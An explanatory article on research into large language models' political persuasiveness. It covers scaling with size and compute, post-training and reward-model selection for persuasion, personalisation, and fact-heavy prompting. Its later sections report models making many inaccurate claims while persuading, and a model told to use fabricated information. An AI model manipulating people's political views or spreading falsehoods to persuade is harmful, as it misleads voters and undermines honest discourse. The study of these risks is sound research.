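# Does AI political persuasion grow with model size? The Oxford and UK AI Security Institute studies

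## Do larger models write more persuasive political messages?

AI political persuasion is the use of large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, to change people's political views. Many of these models' abilities improve as developers make them larger. By 2024, several company leaders and researchers expected persuasiveness to improve in the same way, which would give whoever controlled the largest models the most effective propaganda.

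Two large studies by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have tested that expectation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), came from the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and several other institutions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, joined for the second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

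The PNAS study measures a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers first set these numbers in pre-training, when the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. The *Science* study measures scale by pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this training takes. Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions.

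Both studies measure persuasion with randomised surveys. Participants are randomly assigned either to encounter a persuasive message or to join a control group that does not, so the two groups should be otherwise alike. Everyone then rates their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in percentage points. If the control group averages 50 and the message group averages 56, the effect is 6 points. Many small shifts can produce that difference, so it does not mean that 6% of people changed sides.

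### The PNAS experiment

Some data supported the expectation that larger models would be more persuasive. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated it again. Among both the company's compact models and its larger ones, each new generation shifted ratings more than the last. But new generations usually differ in training data and post-training as well as any change in size, so a trend across five Claude models cannot isolate the effect of size.

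Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of model size. They took 22 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 72 billion, about a thousand times as many. Models within a family mostly share a design and similar training text. The team trained the raw version of each model on the same 10,000 general examples of instructions with good answers, rather than using versions that companies had already post-trained. In a pilot with 2,325 people, this light tuning made a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model about as persuasive as the version post-trained by its developer, Meta. The team also tested two commercial models as their makers supplied them, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus, which were then among the most capable available.

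Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720 messages. Some of the positions were conservative (tighter border restrictions, a work requirement for Medicaid) and others liberal (abolishing the electoral college, voting rights for convicted felons). The team chose issues on which opinion had shifted in an earlier experiment. This makes differences between models easier to detect, but it may also make the effects larger than they would be on issues where people hold firm views.

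In April and May 2024 the team recruited 25,982 US adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research online. Each person was assigned one issue and had a 75% chance of reading a message from a language model, a 5% chance of reading one by a human and a 20% chance of reading nothing. The human messages, one for each issue, came from the same earlier experiment, where they had proved persuasive. Participants gave their opinion only once, at the end. In Anthropic's study participants rated each claim twice, and Anthropic had warned that some might have reported a shift to seem persuadable. Using a single rating and a separate control group reduces that risk.

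### What a tenfold increase in size buys

Messages from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 points toward the position they argued for. The scale measures agreement with a policy just after reading about it, and a reader who moves from 48 to 54 may still vote the same way. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, therefore made too loose a comparison when it likened an effect of this kind to a five-point swing that could decide an election.

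Larger models did better. The persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.87. For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the expected difference is

difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

Doubling the parameters adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.30, or about 2.9 points, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.3. The formula estimates only differences between models. The size of any one model's effect also depends on the issue and the particular message.

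This is a log-linear relation, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. Whether that counts as diminishing returns depends on the unit. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters takes 63 billion more and adds 2.9 points, while the next 2.9 points take another 630 billion. Each added parameter therefore adds less than the one before, and so does each added dollar if cost rises with size. Returns per tenfold increase are steady, though, and a log-linear line has no ceiling. Tenfold steps are a practical unit because developers have often increased size by large multiples.

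Persuasion also depended on much more than model size. After allowing for the model and the issue, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, more than the average gain from a tenfold larger model. That gain also varied by issue. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), plots the ten issues separately. On affirmative action the effects were small and the curve flattened early, while on veterans' healthcare they were much larger and kept rising for longer. It leaves open whether size matters more on some issues, or whether it raises persuasion by a similar proportion on all of them, which would produce a larger gain in points where people are easier to persuade.

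Head-to-head comparisons suggest a smaller advantage for larger models than the slope does. Claude-3-Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. If Claude-3-Opus has 300 billion, as the team assumed, the slope implies a gap of about 4.7 points between them. The discrepancy could be due to curvature in the trend, an unusually persuasive small model, or noise. Under the study's allocation rules, only about 350 people read messages from each of the 14 smallest models, compared with about 2,400 for each commercial model. With so few readers for the small model, a comparison can easily miss a gap of a few points.

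No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. This is consistent with *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled seven studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

### Is there a ceiling?

The log-linear line was the analysis to which the team had committed itself before collecting data. Afterwards Hackenburg and colleagues tried four other curves, to see whether persuasion levels off faster than a logarithm would allow. The one that fitted best was log-logistic. In its usual form it gives average agreement A for a model with N parameters as

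A(N) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (M / N)ᵏ)

where L is a floor, U a ceiling, M the size at which a model is halfway between them and k the steepness of the climb. Plotted against the logarithm of size, it is an S: flat for models too small to persuade anyone, then rising, then flat again.

The table compares the fits. AIC and BIC are standard scores that fall when a curve fits the data more closely and rise with each extra adjustable constant, more sharply for BIC. Lower is better, and the table shows how far each curve is from the best score. The last column gives the average error when the team predicted the result for a language model left out of the fitting.

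| Curve | Behaviour as size grows | AIC above best | BIC above best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | S-shaped, with a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | S-shaped, with a ceiling | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | Same gain per tenfold increase, no ceiling | 9.43 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Power law | Slowly growing gain per tenfold increase, no ceiling | 11.33 | 3.45 | 1.51 |
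| Saturating growth | Fast rise to a plateau | 95.43 | 87.55 | 3.17 |

Saturating growth is the only one of the five curves that clearly fits badly. The other four fit about equally well, especially on BIC and prediction error, but their forecasts differ widely. On the log-logistic curve, a message from a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one from a 300-billion-parameter model, and at 30 trillion the advantage would reach only 1.25 points. On a power law, the advantage at 30 trillion might be as much as 5 points. Extending the original log-linear slope over the same hundredfold range gives 5.8 points, but the team estimated that slope by a different method, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

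So the evidence for a ceiling is a modest difference in fit from an unplanned, exploratory comparison. Another check suggests there is no ceiling. The team added squared and cubed terms to the log-linear model, which would have let the line bend, but neither significantly improved the fit.

The evidence for flattening also depends heavily on two models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, which supply every observation above 72 billion parameters. Neither company has disclosed its model's size. The team deliberately guessed low, at 300 billion, and unconfirmed reports have put the true figure near 1.7 trillion. Using that figure, the S-shaped curves pull further ahead, by 15 to 25 points of AIC, because the same two effects are now plotted at a much larger model size. The evidence for flattening is stronger if the reports are correct, but it still comes from two products whose post-training nobody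 outside the companies can inspect.

The published PNAS paper is worded more carefully than the 2024 preprint, although the sample and the slope are identical. The preprint had "log scaling law" in its title, did not compare alternative curves, and described "an imminent ceiling" for static messages, meaning single texts that the reader cannot answer. The PNAS title refers instead to "diminishing returns", and the text says that "we may soon reach an effective ceiling". The new title is safer because returns per parameter diminish on all the closely fitting curves, whereas the logarithmic curve is only one of these and not the best fit. The preprint's log law and imminent ceiling were also hard to reconcile, since a true logarithmic law would keep adding 2.9 points per tenfold increase in model size indefinitely.

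### Why larger models had an edge

A stronger case for a ceiling on persuasiveness would require explaining why larger models persuade more and showing that this explanation stops applying beyond some size. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, readability and the share of moral and emotional language. They also gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for mostly correct spelling and grammar, keeping to the assigned issue and arguing for the assigned side. Two authors scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4 matched the human judgements 96% of the time, and the team then used it to score the full set.

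Task completion was the only feature that significantly predicted a model's persuasiveness. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models had higher task completion scores. Once the team adjusted for those scores, the association between size and persuasion shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant.

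The natural reading is that larger models are more persuasive simply because they fail at the task less often. A very small model may ramble, drift off topic or argue for the wrong side, which persuades nobody. As models grow, the average effect rises until nearly every message is competent and there is nothing left to gain. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus already had the maximum score for task completion. This explanation would also produce an S-shaped curve, which gives the log-logistic fit some support that the fit statistics alone do not provide.

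Task completion may mediate the effect of size, meaning that size improves task completion, which in turn improves persuasion, but this remains a hypothesis. The experiment randomised which message a person read, but not the size or coherence of the models. Larger models may also choose stronger arguments or better examples, and if those qualities improve alongside coherence, adjusting for coherence will remove their contribution too. The paper says that the inference "should be held lightly". A direct test would have to vary coherence while holding the model fixed, for example by introducing errors into a good model's messages.

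The score is also coarse. Its three yes-or-no judgements can separate usable arguments from broken ones, but can't distinguish adequate arguments from excellent ones. The best models of 2024 got full marks, which means they had stopped failing at the task, but the score can't show whether they still had room to improve.

### How far the result reaches

The PNAS study tested models from spring 2024. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer generation and found that they outperformed real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched. The two results are compatible, because new models differ from old ones in much more than size. Persuasiveness can therefore increase from one generation to the next even if size alone makes little difference.

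The researchers did not train any model to persuade. They estimated that persuasion in their setting would top out at roughly 12 points, averaged across issues, and accepted that such training could raise this ceiling. They also considered whether post-training had made the two commercial models less persuasive, which would have artificially flattened the top of the curve of persuasiveness against model size. They thought this unlikely, because both models wrote every political message without refusing and because making a model less persuasive would probably damage its ordinary writing too.

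The participants leaned liberal, Democratic and female. If such people are easier to persuade, the estimated effects are all too high, but the curve relating persuasiveness to model size should keep its shape as long as the overestimate is similar for small and large models.

The narrowest part of the design is the message, a single text of about 200 words that was the same for every reader and allowed no reply. It is a fair stand-in for a leaflet, an email or a social media post, but the model could not answer objections or find out what the reader cared about. The authors thought it plausible that larger models had persuasive abilities that so short a text could not bring out. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a reliable gain from scale in the *Science* study, which used conversations.

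## Does size matter more in conversation, and what matters more than size?

If larger models are better at answering objections and adapting to the other person, size should matter more in conversation than in a single message. The *Science* study measured the effect of scale in conversation and compared it with the effects of other ways of making a model more persuasive.

### The three experiments

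Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, again recruiting through Prolific. In total, 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, giving 76,977 participations. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions, on subjects from healthcare to national security. The first compared models of very different scale, the second tested post-training meant to make models more persuasive, and the third focused on the newest commercial models.

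Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue, from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Most then exchanged typed messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. They had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. They were paid the same however long they stayed, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

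Asking people for a rating before the conversation makes the estimates more precise. It also brings back a risk that the PNAS design reduced, which is that people report a shift to please the researchers. The control group removes only part of this risk, since its members had no persuader to please. Comparisons between models should be less affected, because everyone who talked to a model gave ratings both before and after.

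### Conversation against a single message

In the first and third experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.94 points more. The message from GPT-4.5, a later and probably larger OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.60 points more.

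Earlier experiments had found no clear gain from interaction. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US experiments run with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. The model either wrote a single message or held a six-turn conversation. In some conversations it argued directly, and in others it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Arguing directly in conversation did no better than a generic message, and motivational interviewing often did worst.

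These results conflict less than they seem to. In the *Science* study, conversation increased the effect of a message by about half. The same proportional gain in the US experiments would have been 1.3 to 2 points, close to the smallest difference that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect. Their conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most.

Neither study isolates the effect of the exchange itself. Nine minutes of conversation leave room for many more arguments than 200 words do, so some of conversation's advantage in the *Science* study may come from the extra material. Argyle and colleagues found that the core arguments were much the same in their messages and conversations, which could be another reason interaction added so little.

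### What tenfold more compute buys

To measure the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had not been post-trained for persuasion. Their pre-training compute ranged from 7.2 × 10²¹ operations for Qwen1.5-0.5B to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3-beta. The relation between compute and persuasion was again log-linear. The last column of the table extends each slope to a hundredfold increase.

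| Models | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval | Points per hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | 3.2 |
| Chat-tuned | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 | 3.7 |
| Developer post-trained | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 | 0.6 |

Only the chat-tuned comparison comes close to isolating the effect of scale. The team tuned these ten open models on the same 100,000 general conversations, so differences in post-training cannot explain why some persuade better. Their effects ranged from 1.24 points for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 8.70 for Llama-3.1-405B. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from two families, Qwen and Llama, and the two with the most compute are both Llamas. But persuasiveness also rises with compute within each family.

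The seven developer post-trained models differ in ways that outsiders cannot see. A company may have put far more work into post-training one model than another, which could hide or exaggerate an effect of scale. In the second experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o each moved people by about 8.5 points, although GPT-4o had roughly 15 times the estimated compute. The compute figures for the commercial models are also outside estimates, and random errors in them would tend to make the effect of scale look smaller. The result therefore shows that scale is a poor guide to which finished product will be more persuasive, but not that extra scale is useless at the frontier.

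Persuasion in conversation may also level off as models grow, though the evidence is weak. Among chat-tuned models, a flexible curve predicted left-out results somewhat better than a straight line, but the improvement was not statistically significant, so the team kept the line. The individual results still look a little like the S-shape that fitted best in the PNAS study. The two smallest models hardly persuade anyone, and the effect then climbs steeply. The last step, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to the 405-billion one, uses nearly six times the compute but adds only 0.75 points, where the line predicts about 1.4. With so few models, that shortfall could easily be noise.

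### Reconciling the two slopes

The PNAS slope was 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size, which looks steeper than 1.83. But the PNAS study measured size in parameters and the *Science* study in compute. Pre-training compute C depends on the number of parameters N and on the amount of training text D, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Qwen1.5-0.5B has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is the figure in the study.

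Increasing parameters tenfold raises compute tenfold if the training text stays the same, and a hundredfold if the text also grows tenfold. A gain of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to between 1.83 and 3.66 points per tenfold increase in parameters, depending on how much the text grows. The PNAS slope falls within that range.

The published results for individual models allow a more direct check. A simple unweighted line through the ten chat-tuned models in the first experiment rises by about 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. Plotted against parameters instead, the same ten results give a line that rises by about 2.8 points, very close to the PNAS slope. (The team's own figure of 1.83 gives precise results more weight and also uses data from the second experiment.)

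Two comparisons suggest that parameters and training text both matter. Qwen1.5-32B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama took similar amounts of compute to train, because the Llama model has a quarter of the parameters but was trained on almost four times as much text. The Qwen model was more persuasive, at 7.35 points compared with 5.24. Among models of about 70 billion parameters, the Llama model was trained on five times as much text as the Qwen one and was more persuasive, at 7.95 points compared with 6.26. The families differ in other ways too, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

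Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that increasing model size may add more persuasive power in conversation than in static messages. There is little sign of this when both slopes are expressed in the same unit. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different countries, issues and tuning data, and the PNAS slope includes much smaller models. A proper test would have small and large models both write messages and hold conversations, with participants drawn from the same pool.

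### Scale against ordinary post-training

The *Science* study's best-known comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The team treated them as equal in scale, so any difference should come from OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. By comparison, the trend across all models predicts a gain of 1.59 points from 10 times the compute of early 2025's frontier models, and 3.19 points from 100 times. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary published alongside the paper, uses the same comparison to argue that post-training matters more than scale.

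The margin is smaller than these figures suggest. The 3.50-point gap is an average over conversations with and without the team's own persuasion post-training. Without that training, the gap was 3.15 points, almost exactly the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. That prediction also depends on the choice of slope, and the slope for chat-tuned models, which is a cleaner measure of scale, gives 3.7 points. A safer conclusion is that OpenAI's update increased persuasion by clearly more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and perhaps by as much as a hundredfold increase would. That is still striking, because updating an existing model is a far smaller undertaking than pre-training a new one with 100 times the compute.

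Another comparison doesn't require guessing at scale, because both models are versions of Qwen1.5-72B. The version the team tuned for ordinary conversation moved people by 6.26 points, while the version post-trained by Alibaba, its developer, moved them by 8.68. This 2.4-point gap is also larger than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute among chat-tuned models. In the PNAS pilot, by contrast, a lightly tuned small Llama model was as persuasive as Meta's own version. Developers' post-training may therefore help more in conversation than in short messages, though one pair of models from each study is thin evidence.

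Some later papers have interpreted the findings as evidence against the importance of scale. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) concludes that architecture and training method outweigh size, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that scaling was not among the primary levers. Yet the gap between the smallest and largest chat-tuned models, more than 7 points, is larger than the gain from any form of post-training in the study, though the largest model took about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Scale matters a great deal in turning a weak model into a competent one, but among models that are already competent, differences in post-training can easily outweigh the differences in scale developers are likely to achieve in the near future.

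### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used two methods to try to make models politically persuasive. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI and Alibaba had not tried to do this with their models.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

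The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would shift. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored each draft, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The persuading model's parameters did not change.

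The team tried every combination of the two methods on a small and a large Llama model. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Model | Neither method | Fine-tuning only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which was not statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning copies everything in a successful conversation, including habits that didn't contribute to its success, while a reward model learns what separates successful conversations from unsuccessful ones. AISI credits the gains to post-training on "validated examples of persuasive conversations", which could easily be mistaken for fine-tuning.

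The paper's abstract says that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This matches the result for the small Llama model with the reward model alone, where persuasiveness rose 51%, from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The percentage is so high partly because the starting point was low. For the large Llama model, the same method produced a gain of 28%.

Developer post-trained models gained much less, an average of 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. The reward model made no difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose among 20 drafts. The team suggests that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose between. The team also considers its results a lower bound, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy, and a reward model that could also choose between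 strategies might do better.

With the reward model's help, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues see a risk in this because a model of this size can run on a laptop, without any safeguards that a large developer might impose. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and it scored a dozen drafts for every reply. The result shows that a small model can write very persuasive replies when a much larger one selects them. The experiment did not test whether a small reward model would choose as well. Anyone copying the method would also need training data, in this case tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

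### Personalisation

Fear of personalised propaganda grew after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the Facebook data of 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Language models could personalise propaganda much further by writing a different message for every voter.

The first test by a member of the team found no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader, such as age and party, and had it write a message for that reader. These messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for messages written without personal data, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

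The *Science* study tested three more personalisation methods in conversation. The team put participants' initial ratings and written explanations into the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the reward model such data. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added as much as 1 point. The 2024 experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size, so the two results are compatible.

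Conversation may also make the benefit of personal data look smaller, because a model given no such data can still respond to what the person writes. The comparison is therefore between some tailoring and a little more. The personal data in the *Science* study covered demographics, politics and opinions about the issue, but not personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes the wider evidence as conflicting and cites work in which messages adapted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

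### Newer models and other kinds of scale

Pre-training compute leaves out much of the computing that goes into a modern model. It excludes both reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened, and computation at the time of answering, such as long reasoning before a reply. The reward model experiment shows that computation at the time of answering can matter for persuasion, since writing 12 drafts and keeping one takes many times the computation of writing a single reply. If developers shift more computing to these stages, a slope based on pre-training alone will become less useful for forecasting.

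Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, but neither estimates how persuasiveness changes with compute. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared four of them in November 2025. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people taking its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. These figures count people who took a side, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale. The order was the same on immigration. Grok 4 came last even though it had scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult test of expert knowledge. In the *Science* study, Grok-3 had also been less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, despite having the most estimated compute of any model.

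*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the latter of which was consistently the most persuasive. In the first two experiments, conversations with AI moved people by 13.9 points on average, compared with 11.8 for the best model without persuasion post-training in the *Science* study. Some of that increase may be due to better models. But every model in those two experiments was told to use the strategy that had worked best in 2025, and the conversations covered ten issues that human debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well.

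## Why do fact-filled conversations persuade, and what happens to accuracy?

Filling the conversation with facts worked best of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in their 2025 *Science* study. They assigned the strategies at random and gave each one to the model as a written instruction, or prompt. Most of the prompts came from research on how people persuade one another.

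### Eight ways to persuade

The table compares each prompt with a plain one that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The effects are averages across all three experiments. The last column shows how many fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Points above or below plain prompt | Claims per conversation |
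|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
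| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Conversations moved people by 10.60 points with the information prompt and 8.34 with the plain prompt. But the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt in the first experiment's opening conversations, which covered only ten issues.

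Moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than the plain prompt. The models mostly used their assigned strategies, according to GPT-4o's grading of 1,000 of the conversations. But the ranking may not hold for human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see an AI as less empathic, which would weaken any strategy that depends on listening. Deep canvassing also takes up part of a short conversation before the arguing starts. Motivational interviewing, a similar technique, also did poorly in the US experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

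The prompt comparison fits the view that new evidence moves most people somewhat in its direction, whatever they believed before, at least when an AI supplies it. Political psychologists have long debated this view. Those who reject it argue that people resist facts that threaten their group identity, so a persuader should appeal to values and identity instead.

### Counting and checking the claims

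To find out what the information prompt had changed, the team counted the fact-checkable claims in all 668,823 messages that the models had written. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short justification with links to its sources. The team counted claims rated above 50 as accurate.

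Two professional fact-checkers tested this procedure on 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the AI's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

This validation is the main weakness in the evidence on accuracy. All 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made few claims and was among the most accurate. Nobody checked whether the procedure works as well on the models that made the most claims. The team also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which usually produces a higher correlation than a random sample would. A high correlation shows that the AI and the fact-checkers ranked messages similarly, but the AI could still be too harsh or too lenient overall.

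### Do more claims cause more persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each of eight prompts with participants' average agreement after the conversation. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

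A second analysis covered every combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation in the study. The team used a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict how many claims each combination would produce. These predictions accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between combinations, and for 75% among developer post-trained models. The figures don't explain why the same model and prompt persuade one person more than another.

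The team assigned prompts at random, so the information prompt itself must have caused the extra persuasion. This does not prove that the number of claims was the reason, because the team did not randomise that number separately. A prompt also changes the tone and structure of the replies, how many questions they contain and how much they respond to what the person says.

More claims didn't always make a conversation more persuasive. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain prompt but was slightly less persuasive. It produced about as many claims as the debate and mega prompts but was 2 to 3 points less persuasive. The content of a claim evidently matters, and telling people that others agree may be weak evidence.

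The number of claims also seems to explain little of the reward model's effect. With the two chat-tuned Llama models, the reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the increase. The reward model must have been choosing replies that were better in some other way, perhaps with more relevant facts.

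Each claim also seems to persuade less when a conversation contains more of them. In the second conversations of the first experiment, the information prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points compared with the plain prompt, or 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, it added 17.5 claims and 2.81 points, or 0.16 points per claim. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of claims, which allows for diminishing returns.

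The broader idea that people respond to information has better support. After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Across prompts, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. This measure doesn't depend on an AI's count of claims, although people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to say they learned something. The 2026 study provides more direct evidence, since limiting the AI's output reduced its persuasiveness to human levels.

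### What happened to accuracy

Across all the conversations, the AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. The information prompt lowered accuracy in all four models in the third experiment, as the table shows. Each cell lists the figure for the other seven prompts first, then the figure for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (%) | Persuasive effect (points) |
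|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Across the four models, accuracy fell further where the prompt added more claims. A simple explanation, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, is that anyone who has to keep producing facts will eventually run out of good ones. Four models are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but it fits the explanation.

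OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model more persuasive and lowered its share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points. The reward model also made the chat-tuned Llama models less accurate, but only by 2.2 percentage points.

The paper's abstract says that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This is a common pattern in the study, but it has clear exceptions:

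- Among chat-tuned models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.
- Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing persuasion.
- In the third experiment, the reward model's small gain in persuasion came with no detectable loss of accuracy.

A developer can improve accuracy without making a model less persuasive, and can sometimes improve both. Accuracy fell most when a prompt or an update greatly increased the number of claims the model made.

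Accuracy figures are safer to compare within a single experiment than between experiments. In the second experiment, the fact-checker rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate. The model was about as inaccurate as the far smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama and worse than the much older GPT-3.5, and Hackenburg and colleagues described the decline in the newest models as concerning. But GPT-4.5 did much better in the third experiment, which used the same set of issues. With the information prompt, its share of accurate claims rose from 56% in the second experiment to 72% in the third, while the August 2024 GPT-4o's share rose from 73% to 84%. The paper does not explain these gaps, which are as large as many of the differences it reports between models.

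### Does falsehood itself persuade?

Inaccurate claims might be a by-product of making many claims, or they might help persuade people, because a model could invent evidence to suit its argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims are more persuasive by telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every 40. Even if false claims were far more persuasive than true ones, an increase that small would barely have affected the result.

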